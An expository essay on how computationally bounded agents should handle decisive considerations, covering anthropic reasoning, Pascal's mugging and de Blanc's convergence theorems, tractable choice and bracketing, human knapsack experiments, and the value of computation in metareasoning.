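# How agents with limited computing power should act on decisive considerations they cannot evaluate

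## What makes a consideration decisive in theory and useless in practice?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. Its standard models describe an agent that has listed every possible outcome, given each one a probability, and finished all the arithmetic. Real agents fall short of this, but often it matters little because what they overlook is small compared with what they have considered. In other cases, what they leave out could be decisive. Nobody can work out an act's effects on the far future, or the chance that we are living inside a computer simulation, yet either might settle a choice outright if we could.

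### The ideal agent and the bounded one

The usual measure of a choice is its expected utility. The agent assigns a number to how much it values each possible outcome of an act, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The rational act is the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility is money, the gamble is worth −5 + 10 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the gamble is worth nothing, so anyone who cares only about money should prefer the first version.

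A bounded agent is one with limited time, memory or computing power, such as a chess player with three minutes left on the clock. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who introduced "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. He wanted economists to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a model of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

A bounded agent lacks logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every consequence of what it believes. A logically omniscient person who knew the definition of pi would also know its trillionth digit. In the 1960s, Leonard Savage, who gave subjective expected utility theory its classic form, observed that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize (the Stanford Encyclopedia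 of Philosophy reproduces the passage). He wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that calculation alone would settle. It can be very large. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent who knows exactly which universe she is in, including its physics and starting conditions, but still cannot tell most of what happens there because she cannot work out the consequences.

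An agent with no logical uncertainty might still not know where in the world it is. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but not that he himself was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses this case and a purer one, David Lewis's pair of gods. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, even though they both know every fact about their world.

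### Decisive and crucial considerations

Here, a consideration is decisive if its full contribution to expected value would outweigh all the others combined. Suppose a charity is choosing between two projects. The first does 10 units more good in the next few years. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would do 100 million units of harm. That chance adds 100 units to the second project's expected value, while everything else favors the first by only 10, so the chance is decisive.

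This differs from dominance in game theory, where one option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The charity's second project doesn't dominate the first, because it does worse 999,999 times in a million. It wins only because one product in the sum is large, and that product depends on a very uncertain estimate of a small chance. If the chance is one in 20 million, the product is only 5 units and the first project is better. If nobody can estimate the chance to within a factor of 20, the charity knows which consideration should settle its choice but can't tell which project to choose.

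In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes a related idea, the "crucial consideration", which would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. It calls for a major change of direction rather than the small correction that an ordinary consideration calls for. Bostrom gives the example of a hiker who is carefully working out a bearing, and how much water to pour away to lighten her load, when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. For a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, he defines a crucial consideration more precisely as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

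Some considerations are both decisive and crucial, but the two notions differ. A decisive consideration may confirm what the agent was going to do anyway, in which case it is not crucial. A consideration can also be crucial without outweighing the others, as when the loose magnet makes the hiker's earlier compass readings worthless.

Crucial considerations are more troubling because they can come in series. Bostrom describes "deliberation ladders", in which each consideration reverses the last. Suppose I am deciding whether to vote. I should, to help the better candidate win. But my vote will almost certainly change nothing, so I should spend the time on something else. But the result affects millions of lives, so even a one in several million chance of changing it is worth a trip to the polling station. But if the election is that close, about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate,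 so either the candidates are about equally good or voters' judgements, mine included, carry almost no information. Bostrom added more steps, stopped only because "we ran out of steam", and saw no reason to think the ladder had a top.

Bostrom suspected that deliberation ladders, in which each new consideration reverses the previous conclusion, are most common for people who try to do the most good on the largest scale. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have learned from the results, but nobody has had feedback on steering the next billion years. When the aim is that distant, it can be unclear even whether an action helps or harms. Bostrom imagines a secretary in a computer science department who sets up a mailing list. The list saves everyone a little time, but its largest effect may be to bring advanced artificial intelligence slightly closer, which he thought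 could make the world worse in expectation.

### How one's own place in the world can settle a choice

Some decisive considerations involve hardly any arithmetic. Suppose two hypotheses about the universe start at even odds. If the first is true, exactly one observer has your evidence. If the second is true, 1,000 observers have it, and you could be any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether the mere fact that you exist with this evidence favours the second hypothesis.

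Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Bostrom named in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, given that you exist and other things being equal. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, applies the assumption by multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the number of observers in your evidential situation, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. If two hypotheses each start at ½, and there is one such observer on the first and 1,000 on the second, the products are ½ × 1 and ½ × 1,000. The second hypothesis then ends up with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

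Under the rival self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from your "reference class", the set of observers you count yourself among. In Carlsmith's version, you multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the fraction of observers in the reference class who share your evidence. If the class contains only people with your evidence, that fraction is 1/1 on the first hypothesis and 1,000/1,000 on the second, so the second hypothesis stays at ½.

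Suppose you can take an action that does 1 unit of good if the second hypothesis is true and 100 units of harm if the first is true, and leave aside what the other observers do. Under SIA, the action's expected value is (1,000 − 100)/1,001, or about +0.9. Under SSA, it is (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5. The evidence and the stakes are the same in both cases, so whether you should act depends only on which assumption you use.

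Both assumptions have implications that are hard to accept. Bostrom rejects SIA partly because of a thought experiment he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. In it, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories that they consider equally plausible. The first theory implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely.

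Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting even this, because SSA's problems seem worse to him. One of them is that nobody has said clearly what determines the reference class. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, or ten humans on tails, and you wake up human. SSA puts the probability of heads at ½ if chimpanzees are outside your reference class, and at 1/11 if they are in it.

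SSA can also produce enormous shifts in probability, as in the "doomsday argument". In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and ordinary evidence gives the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. A randomly chosen human is 1,000 times more likely to have that exact birth rank if the total is 200 billion, so under SSA the probability of the smaller total rises to about 98 per cent. Accepting SIA as well cancels this shift, because SIA favours the larger total by the same factor of 1,000.

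These disputes affect practical priorities. Carlsmith points out that the usual case for putting the long-term future first assumes that we live very early in the history of a vast civilisation, which the doomsday argument makes improbable. The simulation argument also casts doubt on this assumption, since it implies that we are probably simulated if simulated people greatly outnumber others of our kind. SIA and SSA also give different answers to a smaller problem, Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who cannot tell which of several awakenings she is in.

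More computing power would not settle whether to use SIA or SSA, because that dispute is about principle. But an agent that had picked its principles would still need computing power to apply them.

### Three obstacles to working it out

A decisive consideration may be useless in practice because there are too many contingencies to work through. Savage knew this limited his own theory, so he confined it to what he called small worlds, where, as Binmore recounts in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), an agent can always consider every contingency before acting. In a large world, some contingencies cannot be assessed until they arise, and Savage called treating every world as small "ridiculous" and "preposterous". His son recalls in *Decision Analysis in the Chance Age* (2025) that he thought fully rational planning "utterly beyond our power", even for a picnic. Twenty yes-or-no uncertainties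 about a picnic, such as rain or traffic, combine into 1,048,576 possible afternoons, and a complete plan needs an instruction for each. Even that assumes the planner has thought of all twenty, and nobody could list all the uncertainties about an act's far-future effects.

A calculation can also be too long to carry out even when the problem is completely specified. Chess has a finite board and exact rules, so in principle a player could follow every line of play to its end and pick the best first move. Nobody can do this in practice, because the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of moves. Checking one's own beliefs for consistency becomes infeasible even with fairly few beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that 140 logically independent beliefs produce about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases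 to check, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.) Cleverer methods often do better than checking every case, but an agent cannot count on having one for its problem.

More computing power eases both of these difficulties, but it helps much less when the calculation has to include the agent doing it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where the builders will look at the map and then deliberately build something different. The map will be wrong however long the mapmaker works on it. Prediction between agents can fail in a similar way. If two players each try to predict the other by simulating the other's reasoning step by step, each has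 to simulate the other's simulation of itself, and neither ever finishes.

An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. AIXI, the best-known theoretical ideal, avoids this problem by standing outside the world it models. Devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, AIXI is a hypothetical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is not computable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the worlds it considers do not include any that contain a second AIXI. In such a world, any guarantee that depends on the true world being among those considered no longer applies. An agent with unlimited computing power can therefore still be unable to represent its own kind. The same obstacle can arise when an agent asks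 which of several identical agents it is, since what the copies will do depends on reasoning it has not yet finished.

Writers on these problems have proposed three broad responses. An agent can approximate the calculation it cannot finish, as a chess player does by looking several moves ahead and then scoring the position by material, mobility and king safety. It can also set the consideration aside and decide on the rest. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) defends this response for people facing cluelessness, who have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's overall effects are good or bad. Finally, it can fix a policy in advance, choosing the rule that does best in expectation across all the situations it might face, as in the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

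## Can the best choice be computed at all?

An agent cannot always maximise expected utility. Sometimes the expected utilities do not exist or no algorithm can compute them, so more computing power would not help. More often, an algorithm exists but would take far longer than the agent has.

### When the sum has no value

An act with finitely many possible outcomes always has an expected utility. With infinitely many, the agent must add up an infinite series, which may not converge. Suppose a gamble yields 2 units of utility with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit. If every second outcome is instead a loss of the same size, the running total alternates forever between 1 and 0, and the gamble has no expected utility.

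An agent that takes enough hypotheses seriously can face a gamble like these in every choice, however contrived they look. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, a name Bostrom credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal still refuses, because a man who promises 20,000 livres is much less likely to deliver than one who promises 100.

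The mugger then claims magical powers and offers happy days of life. Pascal values every extra day equally, without limit. He puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger promises a large but finite number of days, 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, and the wallet is worth only one day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

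If Pascal made a mistake, it was assigning the same probability to promises of every size. When the mugger promised him livres, he had lowered the probability as the amount rose. To be safe from muggers, he must lower it at least as fast as the promise grows. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this is impossible for a wide class of agents.

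In de Blanc's model, an agent feeds a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back, and cares about the result. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. The theorem puts one condition on its beliefs and one on its values:

- Each of those hypotheses has a positive probability, no lower than some floor that a computer could calculate from the hypothesis's program. The universal prior, which weights each computable hypothesis by the shortness of the program producing it, meets this condition.
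- The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined.

The proof relies on how quickly the outputs of short programs can grow. Given a list of all programs, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n returns for the input in question. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. But because the floor on the prior is computable, a computable function limits the factor by which the prior marks hypotheses down. De Blanc uses the programs that return these largest numbers to build hypotheses that fit all the evidence and have utilities (or disutilities) as large as B. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in size, so the series for expected utility cannot converge.

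If each character of a text takes 8 bits and each bit halves the text's probability, then "10^10^10", which is three characters longer than "10^10", is about 17 million times less probable. But the number it describes is larger by a factor that has almost ten billion digits.

The theorem does not apply to Pascal's first strategy, in which the agent lowers each hypothesis's probability in proportion to the utility it predicts. Expected utility then converges, and the prior no longer has a computable lower bound. But this makes the agent's beliefs about the world depend on what it wants.

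*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents such as AIXI that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on their whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If, for any level of utility, a computer can recognise some finite sequence of perceptions that guarantees more than that level, then every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If the same holds for disutility, every policy's expected utility is undefined, and the agent cannot rank keeping the wallet, handing it over and jumping off a bridge.

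De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that utility depends only on perceptions, as if people cared about their perception of their family and friends rather than those people themselves. Dropping this assumption takes the agent outside the theorem but does not guarantee that the sums converge. An agent could also fall outside the theorem by considering fewer hypotheses or having a utility function that no computer can evaluate. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, which always gives convergent sums.

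A bound does not necessarily stop Pascal from giving up his wallet, though. If his utility cannot exceed 10¹⁵, the mugger's best offer is worth 0.1 and he keeps the wallet, but if the bound is 10¹⁷, the offer is worth 10 and he hands it over. Some theorists would instead discount very small probabilities, an approach that Beckstead and Thomas examine in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

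### An ideal that no computer can reach

With bounded utility the sums exist, but the agent may still be unable to calculate them. The universal prior has a good claim to be the right starting point for an agent that knows almost nothing. Ray Solomonoff showed that if some computable process generates the data, predictions based on the prior quickly approach those of someone who knows the process. Hutter (2003) calls this result central in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*.

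No algorithm computes this prior exactly. To find the probability of a sequence, an agent would have to know which programs print it, and no general method can tell a program that will eventually print it from one that never will. The prior is only "enumerable", which means that a computer can produce better and better lower bounds. For example, it can run the first million programs for a million steps each and add up the weights of those that have printed the sequence, and the true value is at least that sum. Running more programs for longer raises the bound towards the true value, but the agent never learns how close it is. Hutter (2005) adds in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that no algorithm can compute the prior to within a margin of error chosen in advance, which means it is not "estimable" either.

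Suppose an agent is comparing two acts and can compute only lower bounds that converge to their expected utilities. The bounds so far are 0.31 and 0.29. A program that is still running could reverse the order, and the agent may never be able to rule that out.

### Computable, but not in time

Everyday choices usually don't involve unbounded utilities or every computable universe. The options are finite, as in chess, but there can be too many to check. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity* that a shopper who can take or leave each of 10 goods has 1,024 baskets to compare, and that a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods.

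Bossaerts and colleagues call it a false defence to say, as economists often do, that people need not do the calculation, only choose as if they had. If someone's choices always match the answers to a problem, that person has solved it, so the problem cannot be intractable.

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) models a person who faces n decisions at once and picks a lottery in each, as an investor might with n assets. The lotteries may be correlated, and utility depends on all n results together. Camara calls choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. He calls them tractable if an algorithm can produce them from any menu in time at most polynomial in the length of the menu's description. With two options per decision, that length grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of combinations is 2ⁿ.

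This tractability axiom rules out very little. Even an algorithm whose running time grew as the hundredth power of the input size would satisfy it. The axiom restricts how someone chooses across all menus, but not whether they choose correctly from any particular one, since an algorithm can store the answer to that menu.

Camara's first theorem connects tractability with choice bracketing, which means deciding parts of a problem separately. Under narrow bracketing, a person makes each decision as though there were no others. Suppose you will receive up to two fruits, an apple and an orange. You like them equally but can eat only one before they spoil. For each fruit, you choose whether it arrives if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails.

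| Apple arrives on | Orange arrives on | Chance of having a fruit to eat |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | ½ |
| heads | tails | 1 |
| tails | heads | 1 |
| tails | tails | ½ |

The best plan is to hedge, but someone who considers each fruit alone sees two equal chances and has no reason to. If the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, that person will strictly prefer heads for both fruits and go without 49 per cent of the time.

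Narrow bracketing loses nothing when utility is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of one term for each decision. If P ≠ NP and the choices are symmetric, so that relabelling the decisions changes nothing, then by the theorem this is the only case in which a person can be both rational and tractable. Symmetry is plausible for income, since a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. An investor who cares only about total income and always maximises expected utility in a reasonable time must therefore be risk-neutral.

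To prove this, Camara turns a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard into a shopping trip. Take two statements, a and b, and three conditions: "a or b", "not a, or b", and "not a, or not b". The task is to decide which statements are true so as to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Now let three equally likely states of the world stand for the three conditions, and offer the fruit-eater these lotteries:

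- "a is true" delivers an apple in state 1, and "a is false" delivers one in states 2 and 3.
- "b is true" delivers an orange in states 1 and 2, and "b is false" delivers one in state 3.

The chance of having a fruit to eat equals the share of conditions satisfied. Choosing "a is false" and "b is true" covers all three states, and every other combination covers two. Finding the best combination is easy with two statements, but with hundreds, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the logical problem unless P = NP. The same is therefore true of the fruit-eater's problem. Camara shows that a similar construction exists for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

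Without symmetry, a tractable and rational agent has a little more freedom. Suppose someone has to choose between two cities and also decide whether to buy each of 20 products, such as petrol and snow boots, whose value depends on the city but not on the other products. Checking every plan means comparing 2 × 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. A much quicker method is to decide on each product separately for each city, which takes 80 evaluations, and then compare the two cities. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing, and a second theorem shows that rational and tractable choices must be equivalent to some version of it, which means that decisions can interact only sparsely.

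Like most hardness results in computer science, these theorems depend on unproved conjectures. Each conjecture can be stated in terms of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. Each condition has the form "this or that or the other".

| Result | Conjecture it needs | What the conjecture says |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric choices must be narrowly bracketed | P ≠ NP | No algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time |
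| Choices in general must be dynamically bracketed | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | No algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, even with a hint |
| Bracketing can lose almost everything | NP ⊄ P/poly | No algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, even with a hint |

The hint is a text of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the problem. P ≠ NP is the weakest of the three conjectures, and Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

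### Doing better by looking irrational

An agent whose real goal is not separable could bracket anyway. Its choices would then be coherent, in that they maximise the expected value of some utility function, but that function would not be its own. Camara's last theorem is about how much worse the agent can do by its own utility function as a result.

Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total winnings, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. There are 100 equally likely states and 98 decisions. Each decision is between a "crowded" option, which pays 1 in states 99 and 100, and a "spread" option, which pays 1 only in state 1 for the first decision, only in state 2 for the second, and so on.

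A narrow bracketer sees that the crowded option is twice as likely to pay and takes it all 98 times. This wins 98 in two states and nothing in the others, for an expected value of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. The best plan takes the crowded option once and the spread option 97 times. In 99 of the 100 states it pays 1, for an expected value of 0.99. If we scale the example up to 9,998 decisions, the bracketer gets about 2 per cent of the best possible value. Camara proves that for a large class of goals, including this one, every rational and tractable way of choosing can guarantee only a share of the best possible value that shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

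A simple greedy rule does far better. It takes the decisions in order and picks whichever option adds the most value to those already chosen, ignoring later decisions. In the example, it takes the crowded option first because that adds 0.02, while a spread option adds 0.01. A second crowded option would add only about 0.008, so it switches to the spread options and ends up with the best plan. The rule doesn't always find the best plan, but for goals with diminishing returns it guarantees at least half of the best possible value on every menu.

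The greedy rule nevertheless violates the axioms of expected utility, since it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones and no continuous utility function would produce the same choices. An agent can run both the greedy rule and a coherent rule, then keep whichever answer better serves its real goal. It will never do worse than if it had used the coherent rule alone, but an observer would infer different preferences from its choices depending on which options were available.

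This undercuts one reason to obey the axioms, which is that they are supposed to help agents get what they want. A bounded agent may have to break them to get what it wants. The guarantees cover the worst case, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often the bad menus turn up.

Critics raise that point about the whole theory. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and settle for less than the best choice. Camara replies that this person is tractable but not rational, because the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time, and that the definition should therefore be loosened. That seems right, but the theorems then leave open how well an agent can do on the problems it usually meets. Another objection is that people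 are not Turing machines, the idealised computers of complexity theory. Camara answers that the only assumption the results need about people is that they cannot quickly solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard.

### What people do with hard choices

People often bracket choices, deciding each one separately, even when the combined problem is easy. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked subjects to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent of subjects chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better whether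 the subject wins or loses.

Those answers show that people fail to combine the choices, but not that they bracket narrowly. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed three experiments that could test both ideas, with about 100 students in each. One was on investing, one on dividing money between two strangers, and one on shopping for imaginary fruit. Each student made five decisions, some of them in two parts, and the payoff depended on the sum of the parts.

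In the first part of one investment decision, a student split 10 tokens between an asset paying $1 per token if a die showed 1–3 and one paying $1.20 if it showed 4–6. In the second, the student split 16 tokens between two assets that paid $1 each under the same two conditions. Someone who combines the parts can put all 10 tokens on the $1.20 asset, then put 14 of the 16 on the asset that pays on 1–3, and collect $14 whatever the die shows. The most common answer was to split the tokens 4 and 6 in the first part and 8 and 8 in the second, which is riskier, paying either $12 or $15.20, and has a lower average payoff of $13.60.

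Across the three experiments, 40–43 per cent of students made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0–16 per cent made choices consistent with broad bracketing (treating the parts as one problem). After allowing for how much behaviour each model could accommodate, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of students, broad bracketing 13 per cent and something in between 6 per cent. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers on the two-part decisions. In an online follow-up, encouraging people to examine both parts led more of them to do so but had little effect on their choices.

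These results fit Camara's prediction, but they are weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The investment decision has only 187 possible answers, so intractability cannot explain why the students didn't combine its parts. They may have carried over a habit that helps when there are thousands of decisions, or they may not have seen the connection.

For evidence on problems that really are hard, psychologists and economists have turned to the knapsack problem. The aim is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with ten items and a limit of 265:

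| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

A greedy packer who always takes the item with the most value per unit of weight picks the first five and stops at a value of 322. The items worth 141, 74 and 160 make up the best set, which is worth 375. If the weight limit drops by one unit to 264, the best value is 370, and no set that reaches it includes the item worth 141. One can therefore learn little from a near miss about which items belong in the solution, so trying sets at random and updating one's beliefs is a poor way to search.

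Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt, and paid them according to how close they came to the best value. They found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts. On average they reached 97.4 per cent of the best value, compared with 85.3 per cent for filling the knapsack at random. They were clearly not guessing, since they tried only about 14 sets per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 possible full knapsacks, and tended to start greedily and then swap items.

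The same thing that makes a problem hard for a computer made it hard for them. One measure of difficulty is how many items a solver must get right by exhaustive search before greedy packing will complete the best set. About 77 per cent of people found the solution when that number was zero, but only about 7 per cent did when it was four. In the ten-item example it is three. *Computational cognitive requirements of random decision problems* reports that a more general measure of difficulty also predicted worse performance on the travelling salesperson problem and on logical satisfiability. Finding a good approximation can be hard too. In experiments described in the University of Melbourne's *Approximation complexity and human decision-making*, decisions got worse as the best value became harder to approximate.

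Participants in the knapsack experiment also misjudged when to stop. The average gain from further searching soon fell to zero, but they carried on well beyond that point, and those who had found the best set did not seem to realise it. They worked longer on harder problems, but apparently not because they had foreseen the difficulty. Bossaerts (2026) reviews two decades of such research in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* and reports that people do not seem to allocate effort in advance when a choice is hard, and that early brain signals do not track how hard a problem will be. People also do not avoid hard problems, as they would if they treated the uncertainty like unknown odds, which they are known to avoid.

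People search in different ways, so a group can know more than any one of its members. *Resource allocation, computational complexity, and market design* describes three experiments in which people traded securities tied to the solutions of knapsack problems. A single well-chosen security per problem gave accurate prices and spread knowledge well, but a complete set of securities did neither.

Complexity can also make people ignore a consideration they still remember. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked participants to estimate a company's value when either of two models might be correct. When the models were complex, participants acted as if they were certain which was correct, even though their stated beliefs still reflected doubt.

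## How much thought does a decisive question deserve?

The people in the knapsack experiment kept searching long after it had stopped helping. Any agent that cannot finish a calculation has to decide when to stop, without knowing what more work would reveal. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about and how much. Metareasoning is especially difficult when a consideration is decisive, because stakes that large seem to justify any amount of thought.

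### Thinking has a price

Simon answered that an agent can settle for something good enough. In the strategy he called satisficing, the agent sets an aspiration level (the least it will accept), then looks at its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. At first he saw this as a poor substitute for finding the best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that people satisfice because "they have not the wits to maximize".

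Satisficing can be the best strategy if the aspiration level is well chosen. Suppose you are selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and you lose any offer you refuse. Waiting for the next one costs 2. If you have an offer of 80, the next has a one in five chance of beating it, by 10 on average. Waiting therefore gains 2, which is what it costs, so you should take the first offer of 80 or more. If waiting costs 8, the right level falls to 60. But you can work this out only because you know what offers to expect. Someone thinking about the far future doesn't know what to expect from another month of thought.

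The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. He later distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* illustrates the idea with chess. A type II player looks for the best combination of thinking and moving that the clock allows, even if the resulting move may not be the best one available.

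### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this idea precise. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their theory, in which an agent can always either do another computation or act on what it already believes. The value of a computation is the expected value of the act the agent would choose afterwards, minus the expected value of the act it would choose now, minus the utility lost by doing the computation. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

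Suppose that, as far as you can tell, act A is worth 10 and act B is worth 8. A calculation would show that B is worth either 14 (with probability ¼) or 6 (with probability ¾). You would switch to B in the first case and stay with A in the second, so the calculation raises your expected value from 10 to ¼ × 14 + ¾ × 10 = 11. If the effort it takes would be worth 0.4 elsewhere, the net gain is 0.6 and the calculation is worth doing. If B could not be worth more than 10, the calculation would not be worth any effort, because it could not change your choice, however much you would learn about B.

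Now add a consideration about the far future that makes B either 1,000 better or 1,000 worse, with equal probability. The two possibilities cancel out, so the consideration doesn't change what you should do today, but it can still be the one most worth thinking about. If you could work out which possibility is true, your expected value would rise from 10 to ½ × 1,008 + ½ × 10 = 509. Even a calculation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving you the answer would be worth about 0.5, before subtracting the value of the computing power it uses.

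The formula values each computation as if it were the last before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called this the single-step assumption and showed that it does not hold in general. They used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

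The assumption can make an agent stop too early. Suppose each hour of work on a problem uses up 1 unit of value. One hour can never change your choice, but two hours have a 10 per cent chance of gaining you 100 units. Judged by itself, the first hour only loses you 1 unit, so you never start, although two hours would gain you 10 units on average and use up only 2. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that this matters when an agent searches a tree of possible moves, because a computation can make new computations possible as well as revise existing estimates.

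Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example in which the standard calculation misses the value of partial progress. A secret number worth $1,000,000 is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination reveal nothing about the secret number, so the standard calculation gives them no value. But knowing them cuts the number of combinations you might have to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. If each try costs a hundredth of a cent, the cost of trying them all falls from about $110 million to about $105.

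An agent could avoid stopping too early by planning its whole sequence of computations in advance, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence is intractable. In practice, agents have to use fallible rules to estimate the value of thinking.

### Large stakes and falling returns

Suppose you lose 1 unit of value for each hour you spend thinking, and gain 100 units if the thinking leads you to a better choice. The first hour has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and the chance halves with each further hour.

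| Hour | Chance of changing the choice | Expected gain, stakes of 100 | Expected gain, stakes of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 0.625 | 6,250 |
| 16 | 0.00015% | 0.00015 | 1.53 |
| 17 | 0.00008% | 0.00008 | 0.76 |

With stakes of 100, a fourth hour of thought isn't worth spending, so you should stop after three. With stakes of 1,000,000, you should stop after 16. Making the stakes 10,000 times larger adds only 13 hours, because the stakes must double to justify each extra hour.

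The result is very different if the returns do not fall. Suppose every hour has the same 5 per cent chance of producing the answer, however many hours have already failed. With stakes of 100, each hour gains 5 on average and uses up 1, so the agent should carry on until it succeeds, which takes 20 hours on average. With stakes of 1,000,000, it should carry on even if the chance is only 1 in 100,000 per hour and success takes about 11 years on average. If the question is in fact intractable, an agent that never lowers its estimate of its chances will never stop.

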